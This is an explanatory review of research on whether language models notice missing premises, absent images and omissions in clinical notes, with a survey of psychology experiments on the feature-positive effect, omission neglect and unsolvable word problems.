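# Do language models notice what is missing from a problem?

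## What counts as missing, and how noticing it is measured

A problem, document or request may lack something a reader needs to deal with it properly. People often overlook such gaps. They learn less from the absence of a cue than from its presence, and they often judge from partial information without realizing it is partial. Researchers have begun to test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, overlook gaps too. The results depend a good deal on what researchers treat as a gap and what they count as noticing it.

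### A missing premise

The simplest case is a school arithmetic problem with a number removed. In the full problem, James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, each sprint is 60 metres long, and the question is how far he runs in a week. He runs 9 sprints, so the answer is 9 × 60 = 540 metres. Without the sprint length, the total could be 540, 900 or 3,600 metres, and there is no reason to choose one over another.

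Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, a study of how models handle such problems, defined formally what the deletion does. Let P be the set of facts that a problem states (its premises), let Q be the question, and let F(P, Q) be the set of answers that follow logically from P and settle Q. Removing a fact p creates a missing-premise problem if and only if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P without p, Q)| ≠ 1.

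In words, the problem has exactly one valid answer with the premise, and either none or more than one without it. F contains only 540 metres when the sprint length is given, and is empty when it is removed, because no distance follows from the remaining premises. On a strict reading, which counts only the answers that the premises prove, the count can only fall from one to zero, because removing a premise can't add to what the others prove. If we instead count the answers that the remaining facts allow, the count for James rises from one to infinity.

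Under this definition, whether a premise is missing depends on the question. If the question were how many sprints James runs in a week, the answer would be 9 with or without the 60 metres, so deleting that length would leave no missing premise. Deleting a fact also leaves no gap if the problem gives the same information in another form. If the problem also included the 180 metres James covers per session, a reader would not need the length of a single sprint.

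Many test sets use the term "unanswerable", which covers more than missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), for instance, takes its problems from a collection of sound mathematics problems that were altered in one of five ways: deleting key information, making it ambiguous, imposing unrealistic conditions, adding unrelated objects, or deleting the question itself. A model can find an unrealistic condition in the text but not a deleted number, so a good score on a mixed set is weaker evidence that the model notices missing information than it appears.

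### Four situations, and one that only resembles them

Some tests give the model the original text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete poem and a recitation that skipped some of its lines, then asked for the skipped lines. An ordinary file-comparison program could find them, so nobody has to judge whether a line mattered.

When a needed fact is removed from a problem, as in James's case, there is nothing to compare, and the shortened problem still reads well. Someone can find the gap only by trying to work out the answer, or by listing what the answer requires and checking the list against the text.

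A report that leaves out a relevant item is an intermediate case. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies the notes that AI "scribes" draft from medical consultations. A checker can compare the note with the transcript of the consultation. But a note is supposed to be shorter than the conversation, and it is right to leave out most of what was said, so the checker has to decide what the note should have contained. Fox and colleagues did this by listing established facts from each transcript, and they acknowledge that this standard is stricter than good clinical documentation requires. They call the loss of such a fact an omission, and an added or altered statement a commission. Deleting a sentence does not always delete the fact, because about a third of the facts they traced through their complete notes appeared in more than one place.

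A request can also mention an input that it does not supply, as when a patient asks what an X-ray shows but the upload has failed. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing the images from questions about images and counting how often a model describes the absent picture without any sign of doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the same situation under underspecified requests, which leave open something the answer depends on. Another example is a request for a restaurant booking on Friday that doesn't name a city. A missing image should be the easiest gap to notice, because a model doesn't need to understand the question in any depth to tell whether a picture came with it.

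All of these differ from a fact that the model never learned. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built matched pairs of questions that separate the two cases. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is incomplete because more than one film has that title, and the user can fix it by adding the year 2006. A question about who wrote a novel called *Starlight Reverie* is complete, but the novel does not exist, so the model has no knowledge to draw on and rewording the question doesn't help.

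A model may also know a fact that the text lacks. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) removed the passages that accompanied 400 questions, and the model still answered 54 of them correctly and consistently, evidently from memory. It gave a consistent wrong answer to 41 others, and its answers to 175 varied from one attempt to the next. A correct answer to an incomplete question therefore does not prove that the model guessed. James's problem comes from a public set of mathematics questions, so a model that saw the original in training may produce 540 from memory, even though the missing sprint length seems impossible to know.

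*Knowing What's Missing* (2025) distinguishes cases where the text lacks the information needed to answer a question from cases where the text has it but the model fails to use it. The two can be confused because both may end in a wrong answer or a complaint that information is missing.

### The models

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast quantity of text, at first mostly to predict the next word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this first stage pre-training and its result a "base model", which later stages refine. An instruction-tuned model is one that developers have trained further to follow requests, partly on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes the kinds of output that were rewarded more likely.

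Reasoning models have had additional reinforcement learning that teaches them to write out a long chain of thought before they respond, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes for the company's own models. "Instruction-tuned model" usually means one without this training. The rewards often come from mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* that the model gets no practice at questions without a definite answer, because the training problems state everything needed to solve them and the reward is for giving a definite answer.

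### Registering a gap, reporting it, acting on it

Suppose a model receives James's problem without the sprint length. It registers the gap if the absence makes a recognisable difference to its processing. Researchers look for this difference in the chain of thought or in the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing the text. The model reports the gap if its response to the user mentions that the sprint length is missing. It acts on the gap if it does something other than give a number as though the problem were complete.

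There are several ways of acting. Tong and colleagues sort responses into five classes, which fit James's problem as follows:

- The model answers "540 metres" and nothing more, having silently invented the length.
- It assumes openly that a sprint is 100 metres and answers 900.
- It declines, on the ground that the total cannot be worked out.
- It gives a formula, 9 × d metres, where d is the length of a sprint.
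- It asks how long each sprint is.

Broadly defined, abstention is any response that declines to give a definite answer, including a refusal, a formula or a question. Tong and colleagues use the word only for refusals. An openly stated assumption is hard to classify because it reports the gap, and may be just what a hurried user wants, but still leads to a number that the problem does not support.

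A model can recognise that a question is incomplete and still fail to abstain. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a second model read the chains of thought that reasoning models produced on incomplete questions, and checked its verdicts against human ones. One model, a version of Qwen3, recognised in its reasoning that something was missing in 52.9% of cases but abstained in only 21.1%. Judging by the final answers alone, a reader would conclude that the model overlooked nearly four gaps in five, although it had recognised many of them in its reasoning. Even the 52.9% may understate how often the model registered a gap, because a gap can affect a model's activations without appearing in its written reasoning.

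A model can also act correctly without having registered anything. One that declines every question will decline James's.

### Measures

The detection rate is the share of incomplete items that a model flags as incomplete. The false-alarm rate is the share of complete items that it flags. Take 100 problems with a missing premise and 100 complete ones, and three imaginary checkers:

| Checker | Flags among 100 incomplete problems | Flags among 100 complete problems |
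|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 |
| Flags at random, six times in ten | about 60 | about 60 |
| Flags rarely | 40 | 2 |

Of the three checkers, only the one that flags rarely is useful, even though it has the lowest detection rate. It misses 60 gaps, but 40 of its 42 flags are correct. The checker that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. But flags from that checker and the remaining one give the user no information about whether a problem has a gap.

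Real figures can mislead in the same way. In one set-up, Fox and colleagues had a model check clinical notes for both accuracy and completeness. It flagged 40.3% of the notes from which they had removed a fact, but also 31.8% of the notes with nothing wrong, so the first figure alone overstates how well it notices omissions. If a clinic had 1,000 notes and 200 of them had an omission, the model would flag about 81 of those 200 and about 254 of the other 800 at these rates, and about three in four flags would be false.

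The F1 score folds both kinds of error into one number. It combines recall, which is the detection rate under another name, with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Fu and colleagues chose F1 because a model asked which lines of a poem are missing could catch them all by copying out the entire poem. In a poem of 100 lines with 10 removed, that answer has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. A model that lists ten lines and gets eight right has an F1 of 0.8.

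F1 works well there because most of the lines are intact. It is less reliable when half the items have gaps, as in the table above. The checker that flags everything would score 0.67 and the one that rarely flags would score 0.56, even though the second is more useful for almost any purpose.

The abstention rate is the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstains. Its false-alarm counterpart is the over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains all the same. Itai and colleagues report both. Gu and colleagues add a measure that links two of the stages, abstention at detection: of the cases in which the reasoning recognises the gap, the share that end in abstention. For the Qwen3 model this was 40%. (A small trap for anyone reading the two papers together is the abbreviation OAR, which stands for "overall abstention rate" in one and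 "over-abstention rate" in the other, so a high figure is good news in the first and bad news in the second.)

Two studies could report quite different abstention rates for identical responses, because the rates also depend on what the grader counts as abstention. The grader is usually another language model working from written instructions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) instructs its grader to count expressions of high uncertainty and remarks about problems in the question. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses nearly the same instructions but adds "making assumptions", so an answer of 900 metres that openly assumes 100-metre sprints could count as abstention. Fan and colleagues would not count that answer, since they require a model to identify the missing premise and then either decline to answer or ask for the premise.

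Paired discrimination avoids the need to choose a threshold. Fox and colleagues gave a model two versions of the same note, one complete and one with a flaw, and had it score each separately. The measure is the share of pairs in which the flawed version gets the lower score, with ties counting as half. If a model orders six pairs out of ten correctly, ties on two and gets two the wrong way round, its paired discrimination is 0.7. Random guessing gives 0.5, and so does giving every note the same score, so a model gains nothing by being lenient or severe across the board. In ordinary use, a checker in a clinic receives a single note, with no complete version to compare it with, and has to decide whether to flag it. Fox and colleagues therefore treat paired discrimination as an upper limit on what a model could do, and also report detection and false alarms on single notes.

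## Experiments on how people learn from absent cues

Psychologists were studying how animals and people cope with absences decades before anyone tested language models for the same weakness. In most of their experiments, the absence is itself a clue. For example, participants can tell which group a card belongs to because it has no triangle on it. Participants in these experiments always have enough information to answer correctly, whereas someone given James's problem without the sprint length does not. Insensitivity to information that nobody has supplied has a different name, omission neglect. The experiments on absent cues test whether people find it harder to notice and use an absence than an equally informative presence.

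### The feature-positive effect

Jenkins and Sainsbury first reported the effect in pigeons in 1969. *Addition versus deletion as a signal* (Hearst and Wolff, 1989) describes the usual design. A hungry pigeon faces a small disc that briefly lights up green on every trial. On some trials, a small white square also appears in the middle of the green. The "feature-positive" birds get food only after trials with the square, and the "feature-negative" birds get food only after trials without it. Both groups see the same two displays, and both can predict food just from whether the square appears. Yet the feature-positive birds do considerably better, and the feature-negative birds often show little or no learning, especially when the square is inconspicuous.

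The effect also appears in experiments without pigeons or food. In *A feature positive effect in conditioned suppression* (Reberg and Leclerc, 1977), rats learned faster when an added stimulus meant that an electric shock was coming than when it meant that no shock was coming.

Newman, Wolff and Hearst established the feature-positive effect in people in 1980. Rassin (2023) describes their typical experiment in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*. Each card had four symbols on it, such as a triangle, a square, a circle and an asterisk. Participants guessed whether the card was "good", heard whether they were right, and continued until they had found the rule. For some participants, a card was good if it had a triangle, and for the others, it was good if it had no triangle. The first group needed 17.8 trials on average, and the second needed 62.9.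 Tufts University's *Concepts*, a guide to a classroom version with numbers instead of symbols, reports that the vast majority of students find the present number within ten trials, while hardly any find the absent one within twenty.

The distinguishing feature can be a relation as well as an object. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature* (McCann, Dykeman and colleagues, 1986), the feature was a match between two letters on one side of a card. People again needed fewer trials to discover that a match counted than to discover that the lack of one did. A version that required no learning comes closer to *AbsenceBench*. Adults looked for the six items that distinguished two versions of a dinner place setting, one with 15 items and one with 9. They found more of the items when these were additions than when they were deletions.

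Newman, Wolff and Hearst compared two groups of people, so they could not measure how much harder an absence is for any one person. In 1982, Richardson and Massel had each participant do both tasks. The rule was the presence of one letter in one task and the absence of another letter in the other. People needed 39 trials to learn the presence rule and 59 to learn the absence rule. That is still a large difference, but the ratio is 1.5, compared with 3.5 in the study by Newman, Wolff and Hearst.

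Richardson and Massel also found that participants no longer found a rule about the absence of a letter harder to learn if they had first learned a rule about the presence of the same letter. Perhaps the hard part of learning from an absence is thinking of what to look for, and these participants already suspected that the letter mattered. Practice at the task may have helped them too.

### Differences between individuals

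Rassin wanted a test of how strong the effect is in a given person. On each of ten pages, participants saw ten groups of symbols, some of which included a picture of a cat, and had to work out what predicted the cat. The predictor was the presence of a symbol, such as a star, on five pages and the absence of one, such as a square, on the other five. The 82 students who took the test solved an average of 2.93 of the five presence problems and 2.52 of the five absence problems.

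The gap of about 0.4 of a problem is statistically significant but small, and students varied a good deal. About 40% did better on the presence problems, another 40% did equally well on both kinds, and 20% did better on the absence problems. Another 66 students took the test twice, five weeks apart, and their two scores correlated at only 0.34. Rassin had hoped to find something like a personality trait but concedes that the data cast doubt on it. The expected link with neuroticism did not appear, though there was a link with introversion, which no theory had predicted.

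The effect may be so much smaller here than in 1980 because the studies used different measures and tasks. Newman, Wolff and Hearst counted trials until people found the rule, while Rassin counted solved problems. Rassin's participants could also see all ten groups of symbols at once and compare them with no time limit. People who see one card at a time have to remember what was on the earlier ones, which is probably harder when the answer is something absent. The 3.5 to 1 ratio is therefore a poor guide to how badly people do when they can reread the material. All of Rassin's participants were students, and more than four in five were women, so the proportions may not hold for people in general.

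### Weighing absent evidence

*Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime* (Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues, 2013) tested how 126 university students in Milan judged the worth of a piece of evidence when they were given the numbers, rather than having to learn a rule from feedback. The title refers to a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's silence is the vital clue.

Each student worked through 18 problems about two decks of 100 cards. A table showed how many cards in each deck had a B, a C, a D and so on. The student had to imagine that an experimenter had chosen a deck at random and drawn one card from it. The student learned which letters were on the card and which were not, then judged whether it more probably came from deck 1, deck 2, or either with equal probability.

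In one problem, 90 of the cards in deck 1 had a B, 70 had a C, 95 had a D and 96 had an F. In deck 2 the numbers were 2, 22, 10 and 10. The card had a B and a C, but no D and no F. The letters on the card favour deck 1 by a factor of about 143:

(0.90 × 0.70) / (0.02 × 0.22) ≈ 143.

The absent letters favour deck 2 by a factor of 405:

(0.90 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.04) = 405.

So deck 2 is more likely, with odds of 405 to 143, or a probability of 74%. Someone who looked only at the letters on the card would be almost certain it was deck 1.

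In every problem, the present letters pointed to one deck and the absent letters pointed to the other. In a third of the problems, the present letters were the stronger evidence, in another third the absent letters were, and in the rest the two cancelled out. The table shows the students' choices, averaged over each kind of problem.

| Stronger evidence | Chose the deck favoured by present letters | Chose the deck favoured by absent letters | Chose "equally probable" |
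|---|---|---|---|
| Present letters | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| Absent letters | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| Neither | 40% | 31% | 29% |

When the absent letters were the better guide, only 27% of answers were correct, fewer than if the students had ticked one of the three boxes at random. The students took some account of the absent letters, because they chose the deck favoured by the present letters less often when it was wrong (57%) than when it was right (64%). But this difference is very small given that the right answer had changed.

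Across the 18 problems, average confidence was also higher on problems where more students chose the answer suggested by the present letters (a correlation of 0.67), but it was not significantly related to how many students answered correctly.

Cherubini and colleagues also found that the more informative the absent letters were, the fewer students chose the deck those letters favoured, which they call intriguing. But they had made the present and absent letters almost equally informative in each problem, so when the absent letters were strong evidence, the present letters were too. Students drawn to strong present evidence would produce this pattern even if they ignored the absent letters.

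The table gave the number of cards with each letter, so students had to subtract from 100 to get the number without it. To test whether this caused the bias towards present features, Cherubini and colleagues gave a third of the students both numbers, and another third only the number of cards without each letter. Neither change made an appreciable difference to the choices. Three further experiments with abstract materials compared features that can simply be removed, like a letter on a card, with features that something else must replace, like the colour red, since an object that is not red must be some other colour. People relied mainly on what was present with both kinds of feature, but less so when the feature had to be replaced and the table also gave explicit figures for its absence.

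Doctors routinely have to weigh absent symptoms. For example, if a patient with an overactive thyroid does not have bulging eyes, that is evidence against Basedow's disease, a common cause of the condition. A doctor who underrates absent signs will give this evidence too little weight. Yet the only earlier study that Cherubini and colleagues found on this question, published in 1981, observed physicians in a real clinic and found no significant neglect of absent symptoms. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, who ran the study, were cautious about this result. If the absence of one symptom usually goes with the presence of another, a physician who attends only to present symptoms will seem to be using the absent one. Another possible explanation is that doctors learn through practice which absences matter, whereas students given an unfamiliar deck of cards have no such practice.

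Neglecting absent cues can make people too sure of what they already believe. When people test a hypothesis, they tend to look for features they would expect if it were true. Finding such a feature raises their confidence, but if they give little weight to absences, failing to find one won't lower it enough. Rassin found a modest sign of such a connection in 78 students. He asked them to imagine that an object was behind one of two doors and that they had a hunch it was behind the black one. Opening either door would settle the question. The 63% who chose to open the black door had shown a larger feature-positive effect on the cat test than the others (1.06 problems versus 0.21).

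People also give little weight to absences when they judge whether two things are related. Suppose that 15 patients took a medicine and recovered, 5 took it and did not recover, 9 recovered without it, and 3 neither took it nor recovered. The recovery rate was three quarters with or without the medicine, so the medicine made no difference. Seeing this requires all four numbers. But McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007) recount in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment* that decades of studies have found that cases with both things present influence people's judgements most and cases with neither influence them least. This held even among participants who said that all four kinds of case were equally important.

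### Proposed explanations

Psychologists have suggested several reasons for the asymmetry in people. A present symbol is a more obvious candidate for a cause, and people are more familiar with causes that are present than with causes that are absences. Memory may also matter. People only have to recognise a present symbol, but to identify an absent one they have to recall which earlier symbols are missing, and the number of things absent from a card is unlimited. Rassin, who sets out these ideas, says that nobody has tested them, and quotes Lotz and colleagues, who wrote in 2012 that "no single theory of learning can provide a wholly satisfactory explanation".

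Animal researchers have got further, because they can control what an animal experiences. An older account explains the pigeon experiments without assuming that absence is especially hard to learn from. On this account, a bird pecks at whatever visible thing best predicts food. For the feature-positive birds, that is the square, which appears only when food is coming, so they do well. For the feature-negative birds, it is the green light, which also comes on when there is no food, so they do badly.

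Hearst and Wolff tested this by removing the intervals between trials. The key now stayed green for the whole session, and the signal for food was either the appearance of the white square or its disappearance. Within a session, the two signals predicted food equally well. In one condition, all seven birds that had to respond to the square's appearance reached 90% correct pecks by the fourth day, but only one of the seven that had to respond to its disappearance did. Appearance had the advantage in every comparison in four experiments, including some with a tone instead of the square.

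The older account is partly right. The birds in the disappearance groups did far better than birds usually do on the feature-negative task, so evening out the predictions removed much of the difficulty. Hearst and Wolff also point out a flaw in their procedure. The birds saw no signals between sessions, so over a whole day the appearance of a signal was still the better predictor of food.

Another explanation comes from theories in which animals learn only from surprises. In the best-known, the Rescorla–Wagner theory, an animal's expectation changes on each trial in proportion to the difference between what happened and what it expected. In a feature-negative task, the square means that no food is coming. A bird starts training with no expectation of food, so it isn't surprised when none arrives and learns nothing about the square. It must first learn to expect food from the green light.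 In a feature-positive task, the bird gets food with the square from the beginning, so it can start learning about the square right away. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (2014), a review of research on pigeons, explains the faster learning in feature-positive tasks this way, and Reberg and Leclerc discuss their rats in terms of the same theory. The theory fits a bird better than a student with a printed table of probabilities, who doesn't need to build up an expectation by trial and error.

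The effect may also be partly inborn. Events that matter for survival, such as the arrival of food or a predator, usually involve something appearing, so a nervous system may react more strongly to appearances. Hearst and Wolff cite a study that found the effect in chicks one to four days old, which had had little time to learn it. Newman, Wolff and Hearst suggested that things are absent more often than they are present, so a presence usually carries more information. If they are right, paying less attention to absences may often be sensible.

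### Whether the neglect is an error

The value of a clue depends on how probable it is under each of the hypotheses it is meant to decide between. Call them A and B, and let the clue have probability p if A is true and q if B is true. Its likelihood ratio is p/q, the number by which anyone who finds it should multiply the odds on A. If the clue is absent, the multiplier is (1 − p)/(1 − q). A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further a ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the observation tells us. (The factors of 143 and 405 in the card problem are likelihood ratios for several letters at once.)

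| Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true | Ratio if the clue is present | Ratio if the clue is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 0.33 |

In the top row, someone who starts with even odds should raise the probability of A to 75% if the clue is present, but lower it only to 44% if it is absent. In the bottom row, presence should raise the probability only to 56%, while absence should lower it to 25%. In general, if p is larger than q, presence is more informative than absence when p/q is greater than (1 − q)/(1 − p), which simplifies to p + q < 1. So presence is more informative when the clue is uncommon overall, absence is more informative when it is common, and the two are equally informative when p and q add up to 1, as in the middle row.

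By this reasoning, people should notice an absence more when they had good reason to expect the thing to be there. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) derives this prediction from probability theory and tests it in two experiments. The prediction is also relevant to incomplete problems. An arithmetic problem that asks for a distance nearly always includes the lengths needed to work it out, so a missing length is strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

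McKenzie and Mikkelsen use the rarity of most properties to defend how people judge whether two things are related. Suppose that two properties each occur in one person in ten, and we want to know whether their correlation is 0.5 or zero. If it is zero, 1% of people have both properties and 81% have neither. If it is 0.5, the figures are 5.5% and 85.5%. Observing a person with both properties therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 5.5 in favour of a correlation, while observing a person with neither gives a ratio of only 1.06, which is almost no evidence. So if most properties are rare, people are right to almost ignore the cases with neither. McKenzie and Mikkelsen argue that most of the properties people have words for, such as being red or having a fever, are rare.

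If this is why people favour presence, they should favour absence when absence is the rare case. McKenzie and Mikkelsen showed 160 students records of 50 people in which a gene variant and a personality trait were either both rare (10% of people) or both common (90%). They asked which was better evidence of a connection, a person with both or a person with neither. When the properties were rare, 16% of students chose the person with neither, and when they were common, 39% did. This shift was in the right direction, but most students still chose the person with both properties when that was the weaker evidence.

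The preference did reverse in a second experiment, with 306 students and a more familiar subject. Participants looked for a connection between pupils' emotional health and whether they finished school. Some saw records with a yes or no for "emotionally disturbed" and "dropped out", and others saw the same facts recorded under "emotionally healthy" and "graduated". Under both sets of labels, most chose the disturbed pupil who had dropped out as the stronger evidence, even when that pupil's record showed two noes. With an unfamiliar gene variant and personality type, most participants chose whichever case had two yeses.

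McKenzie and Mikkelsen suggest that participants may have translated "did not graduate" into "dropped out", turning an absence into a presence before they judged it. Participants would still be sensitive to rarity, but their ability to use an absence would be more limited, because it would depend on having a ready name for what takes its place. This explanation would also fit the experiments with colours, in which the bias weakened for features that something else had to replace.

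Rarity made little difference in the card experiments of Cherubini and colleagues. They varied how many letters a card had and how many it lacked, on the theory that students would pay more attention to absent letters when these were outnumbered. Students did so only in problems where the evidence was evenly balanced and the letters were of little use anyway. In those problems, 49% chose the deck favoured by the present letters when the card had two letters and lacked three, compared with 30% when it had three and lacked two. There was no consistent change in the other problems. This is a weak test of the rarity defence, which concerns how common an absence is in the world, not how many absences are on one card.

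But the card problems also count against the defence because the table gave the students the exact frequency of every letter, so they did not need a general assumption about how often things are absent. In the worked example, the absence of a D favours deck 2 by 18 to 1, while its presence would have favoured deck 1 by only 9.5 to 1. Rarity may well explain why people have a habit that serves them well when they know nothing about the frequencies, but here it led most of the students to the wrong deck even though they had the frequencies in front of them.

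### Warnings

People do better when someone tells them that an absence might matter. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, Rassin (2014) told participants that the solution to a problem might lie in the absence of a symbol, and the feature positive effect shrank. By contrast, Cherubini and colleagues' students did no better when the table included the frequencies of absent letters. One difference is that Rassin told people to consider absences, while the extra figures only made this easier for people who had already thought of it. The tasks were also quite different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

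Examples can shift the effect in either direction. In another experiment from Rassin's laboratory, some participants saw an example whose answer was the presence of a symbol and then solved five problems of that kind, while others did the same with absence. Each group got better at the kind of problem it had practised. In a later, seemingly unrelated task, the participants who had practised on presence also became more inclined to seek information that agreed with what they already thought.

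## Experiments on how people handle incomplete information

Participants in the experiments on absent cues had all the information they needed. People making real decisions often don't, and they may have no way to tell that something is missing. To study how people handle missing information, consumer psychologists leave features out of product descriptions, and education researchers have given children unsolvable arithmetic problems.

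### Products described by a few of their features

In 1992, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr found that people with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated a camera as highly, and as confidently, after reading a short list of good features as after a long one, even though the short list gave them less reason for enthusiasm. Experts were more cautious, and so were people who had been made aware that information was missing.

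Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, suggest that this omission neglect occurs because most people have no settled list of what matters in a camera or a bicycle, so they take one from the description in front of them. To test this, they had 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some students read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and others about its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. The students then listed the features they thought most important in any bicycle. On average, they named 2.25 of the four features they had just read about and 1.23 of the four that the other group had read about.

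The difference was largest among students who knew least about bicycles (2.31 versus 1.00). It was not statistically significant among those who knew most (2.22 versus 1.78), but that group had only 18 students, so the experiment can't show that expertise removes the bias.

People can also notice what a product description lacks when they see a second product. In the next experiment, 83 students read about a car with a low price and three good points. Some of them also read about a similarly priced car with six other good points. On a scale from −4 to +4, students rated the first car 1.29 on its own and 0.66 beside the second. The students who saw both cars also gave no special importance to the first car's three features. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the first car's rating may have been lower partly because the second car was more impressive.

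Readers might reasonably assume that a writer mentions whatever matters most. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the bicycle experts should have made the same assumption. But experts can also use their own knowledge to judge the writer's choice of features, so the objection is not conclusive.

Smaller changes in a person's state of mind also seem to affect whether they notice missing information. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014) found in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* that people were more sensitive to missing information when thinking concretely than when thinking abstractly. In *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022), students who had just done a word-association task with cheerful words such as "kittens" were less inclined to buy a pen described by only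 four features than students who had worked with neutral words. In a later experiment in the same paper, the effect appeared only when the description left out something important, which suggests that the cheerful participants were reacting to the omission.

A buyer who notices that information is missing still has to draw the right conclusion. A seller with a good safety record benefits from publishing it, so game theory predicts that buyers will treat silence as bad news. *Missing Product Information Doesn’t Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes experiments in which people were much too forgiving of sellers who deliberately withheld information.

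### Lists with branches cut off

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012) used one that showed why a car might not start. Participants imagined 100 cars that had failed to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Some saw a tree with six specific causes, such as a flat battery or a faulty fuel system, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Others saw only three of the specific causes and the "all other problems" branch.

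Suppose that people with the full tree attribute 40 of the 100 failures to the three causes that the shorter tree lacks. Leaving those causes off the tree doesn't make them rarer, so people with the shorter tree should add the 40 to "all other problems". In the experiment, they instead assigned many of those failures to the three causes they could see. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. They found this in experienced mechanics as well as students, so expertise helps less than the bicycle experiment might suggest.

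Sanbonmatsu and colleagues adapted the design for their third experiment. They had 98 business students read about three features of a car and divide 100 percentage points among features by importance. Some students had a list of all nine features used in the study, and others had only the three they had read about. Both lists ended with "all other attributes". The three features received 34.7% of the weight on the long list and 80.8% on the short one, which left 65.3% and 19.2% for everything else about a car. The students with the long list also rated the car about 1.3 points lower on the scale from −4 to +4, and were less satisfied that they had enough information to judge it.

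Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people give too little weight to the "all other" branch: the missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes (credibility). Such trust would be a fairly sensible reason for missing a gap.

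### The illusion of information adequacy

Fischhoff's participants could in principle have thought of the missing causes themselves. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, studied a harder case, in which people had no way to work out what they had not been told. They define the illusion as people's assumption that the information they have is enough to understand a situation. Their example is a driver who honks at a stopped car, unaware that a woman with a pushchair is crossing in front of it.

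Of 1,501 Americans recruited online, 1,261 passed an attention check and stayed in the study. They read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, and recommended whether it should merge with another school or stay separate. The 252 people in the control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and only one side's arguments, with 503 reading those for merging and 506 those for staying separate.

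The partial articles strongly affected people's recommendations. In the control group, 55% favoured a merger, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the case for merging and about 23% of those who had read only the case against. Each group also thought that most other people would agree with them.

Half of the people who read partial articles then answered questions about the information they had. They rated it as adequate as the control group rated the full article, and felt just as competent to make the decision. Reported confidence averaged 71 out of 100 among everyone who read a partial article, compared with 65 in the control group.

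People who read a partial article may have been more confident mainly because its arguments all supported the same side, not because there were fewer of them. The control group had to weigh three arguments on each side. A one-sided article with six arguments might have made readers more confident still. The adequacy scale also measured more than whether the information seemed complete. It combined ratings of quantity with ratings of how relevant, important, believable and trustworthy the information was, so someone could give the article a high score for being believable without having considered whether it was complete.

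The other half of the people with partial articles then read the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected them to stick to their first opinion, and most did: 64% of those who had started with the case for merging and 68% of those who had started with the case against. But enough people changed their minds to remove the difference from the control group. Overall, 52% now recommended a merger, compared with 55% of the control group. Average confidence fell from 71 to 67. So the missing information still changed opinions when people read it later, at least about an invented school on which nobody had strong feelings. Gehlbach and colleagues suspect that people would be less likely to change their minds on a subject such as capital punishment.

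### How old is the captain?

The best-known experiments with unsolvable problems began in Grenoble in 1980. *I added the numbers, it’s math!* (Molina, Strohmaier and Reiss, 2018) describes how researchers there told primary-school children that a ship was carrying 20 sheep and 6 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Most of the children in the first two grades added the two numbers and gave the total as his age.

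Later studies disagree about whether children grow out of this. *Development of Children's Solutions of Non-Standard Arithmetic Word Problem Solving* (Jiménez and Verschaffel, 2014) reviews several. Baruk reported in 1985 that 88% of children in grades 1 and 2 "solved" a version with 26 sheep and 10 goats, but only 38% in grades 3 and 4 did. Radatz had found the opposite in 1983, when the share of children who tried to work out an answer rose from 10% in kindergarten to 60% in grade 4. In 1994, Selter told third graders that a shepherd was 27 years old and had 19 sheep and 10 goats, then asked his age. Half of them did a calculation, so children can fail at these problems even when no information is missing.

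Children who give an absurd answer have sometimes noticed that something is wrong with the problem. When Selter asked children to explain their answers, some invented a story to justify them, such as a captain who bought one animal for each year of his life. Molina and colleagues gave five nonsensical problems to 48 pupils in Berlin, half of them in a mathematics class and half in a language class, and interviewed each class afterwards. One pupil had added the numbers because it was maths, but saw what was wrong as soon as the researcher read the problem aloud. Another had started a calculation, then crossed it out after rereading the question. A third wrote down a sum and put a question mark beside it.

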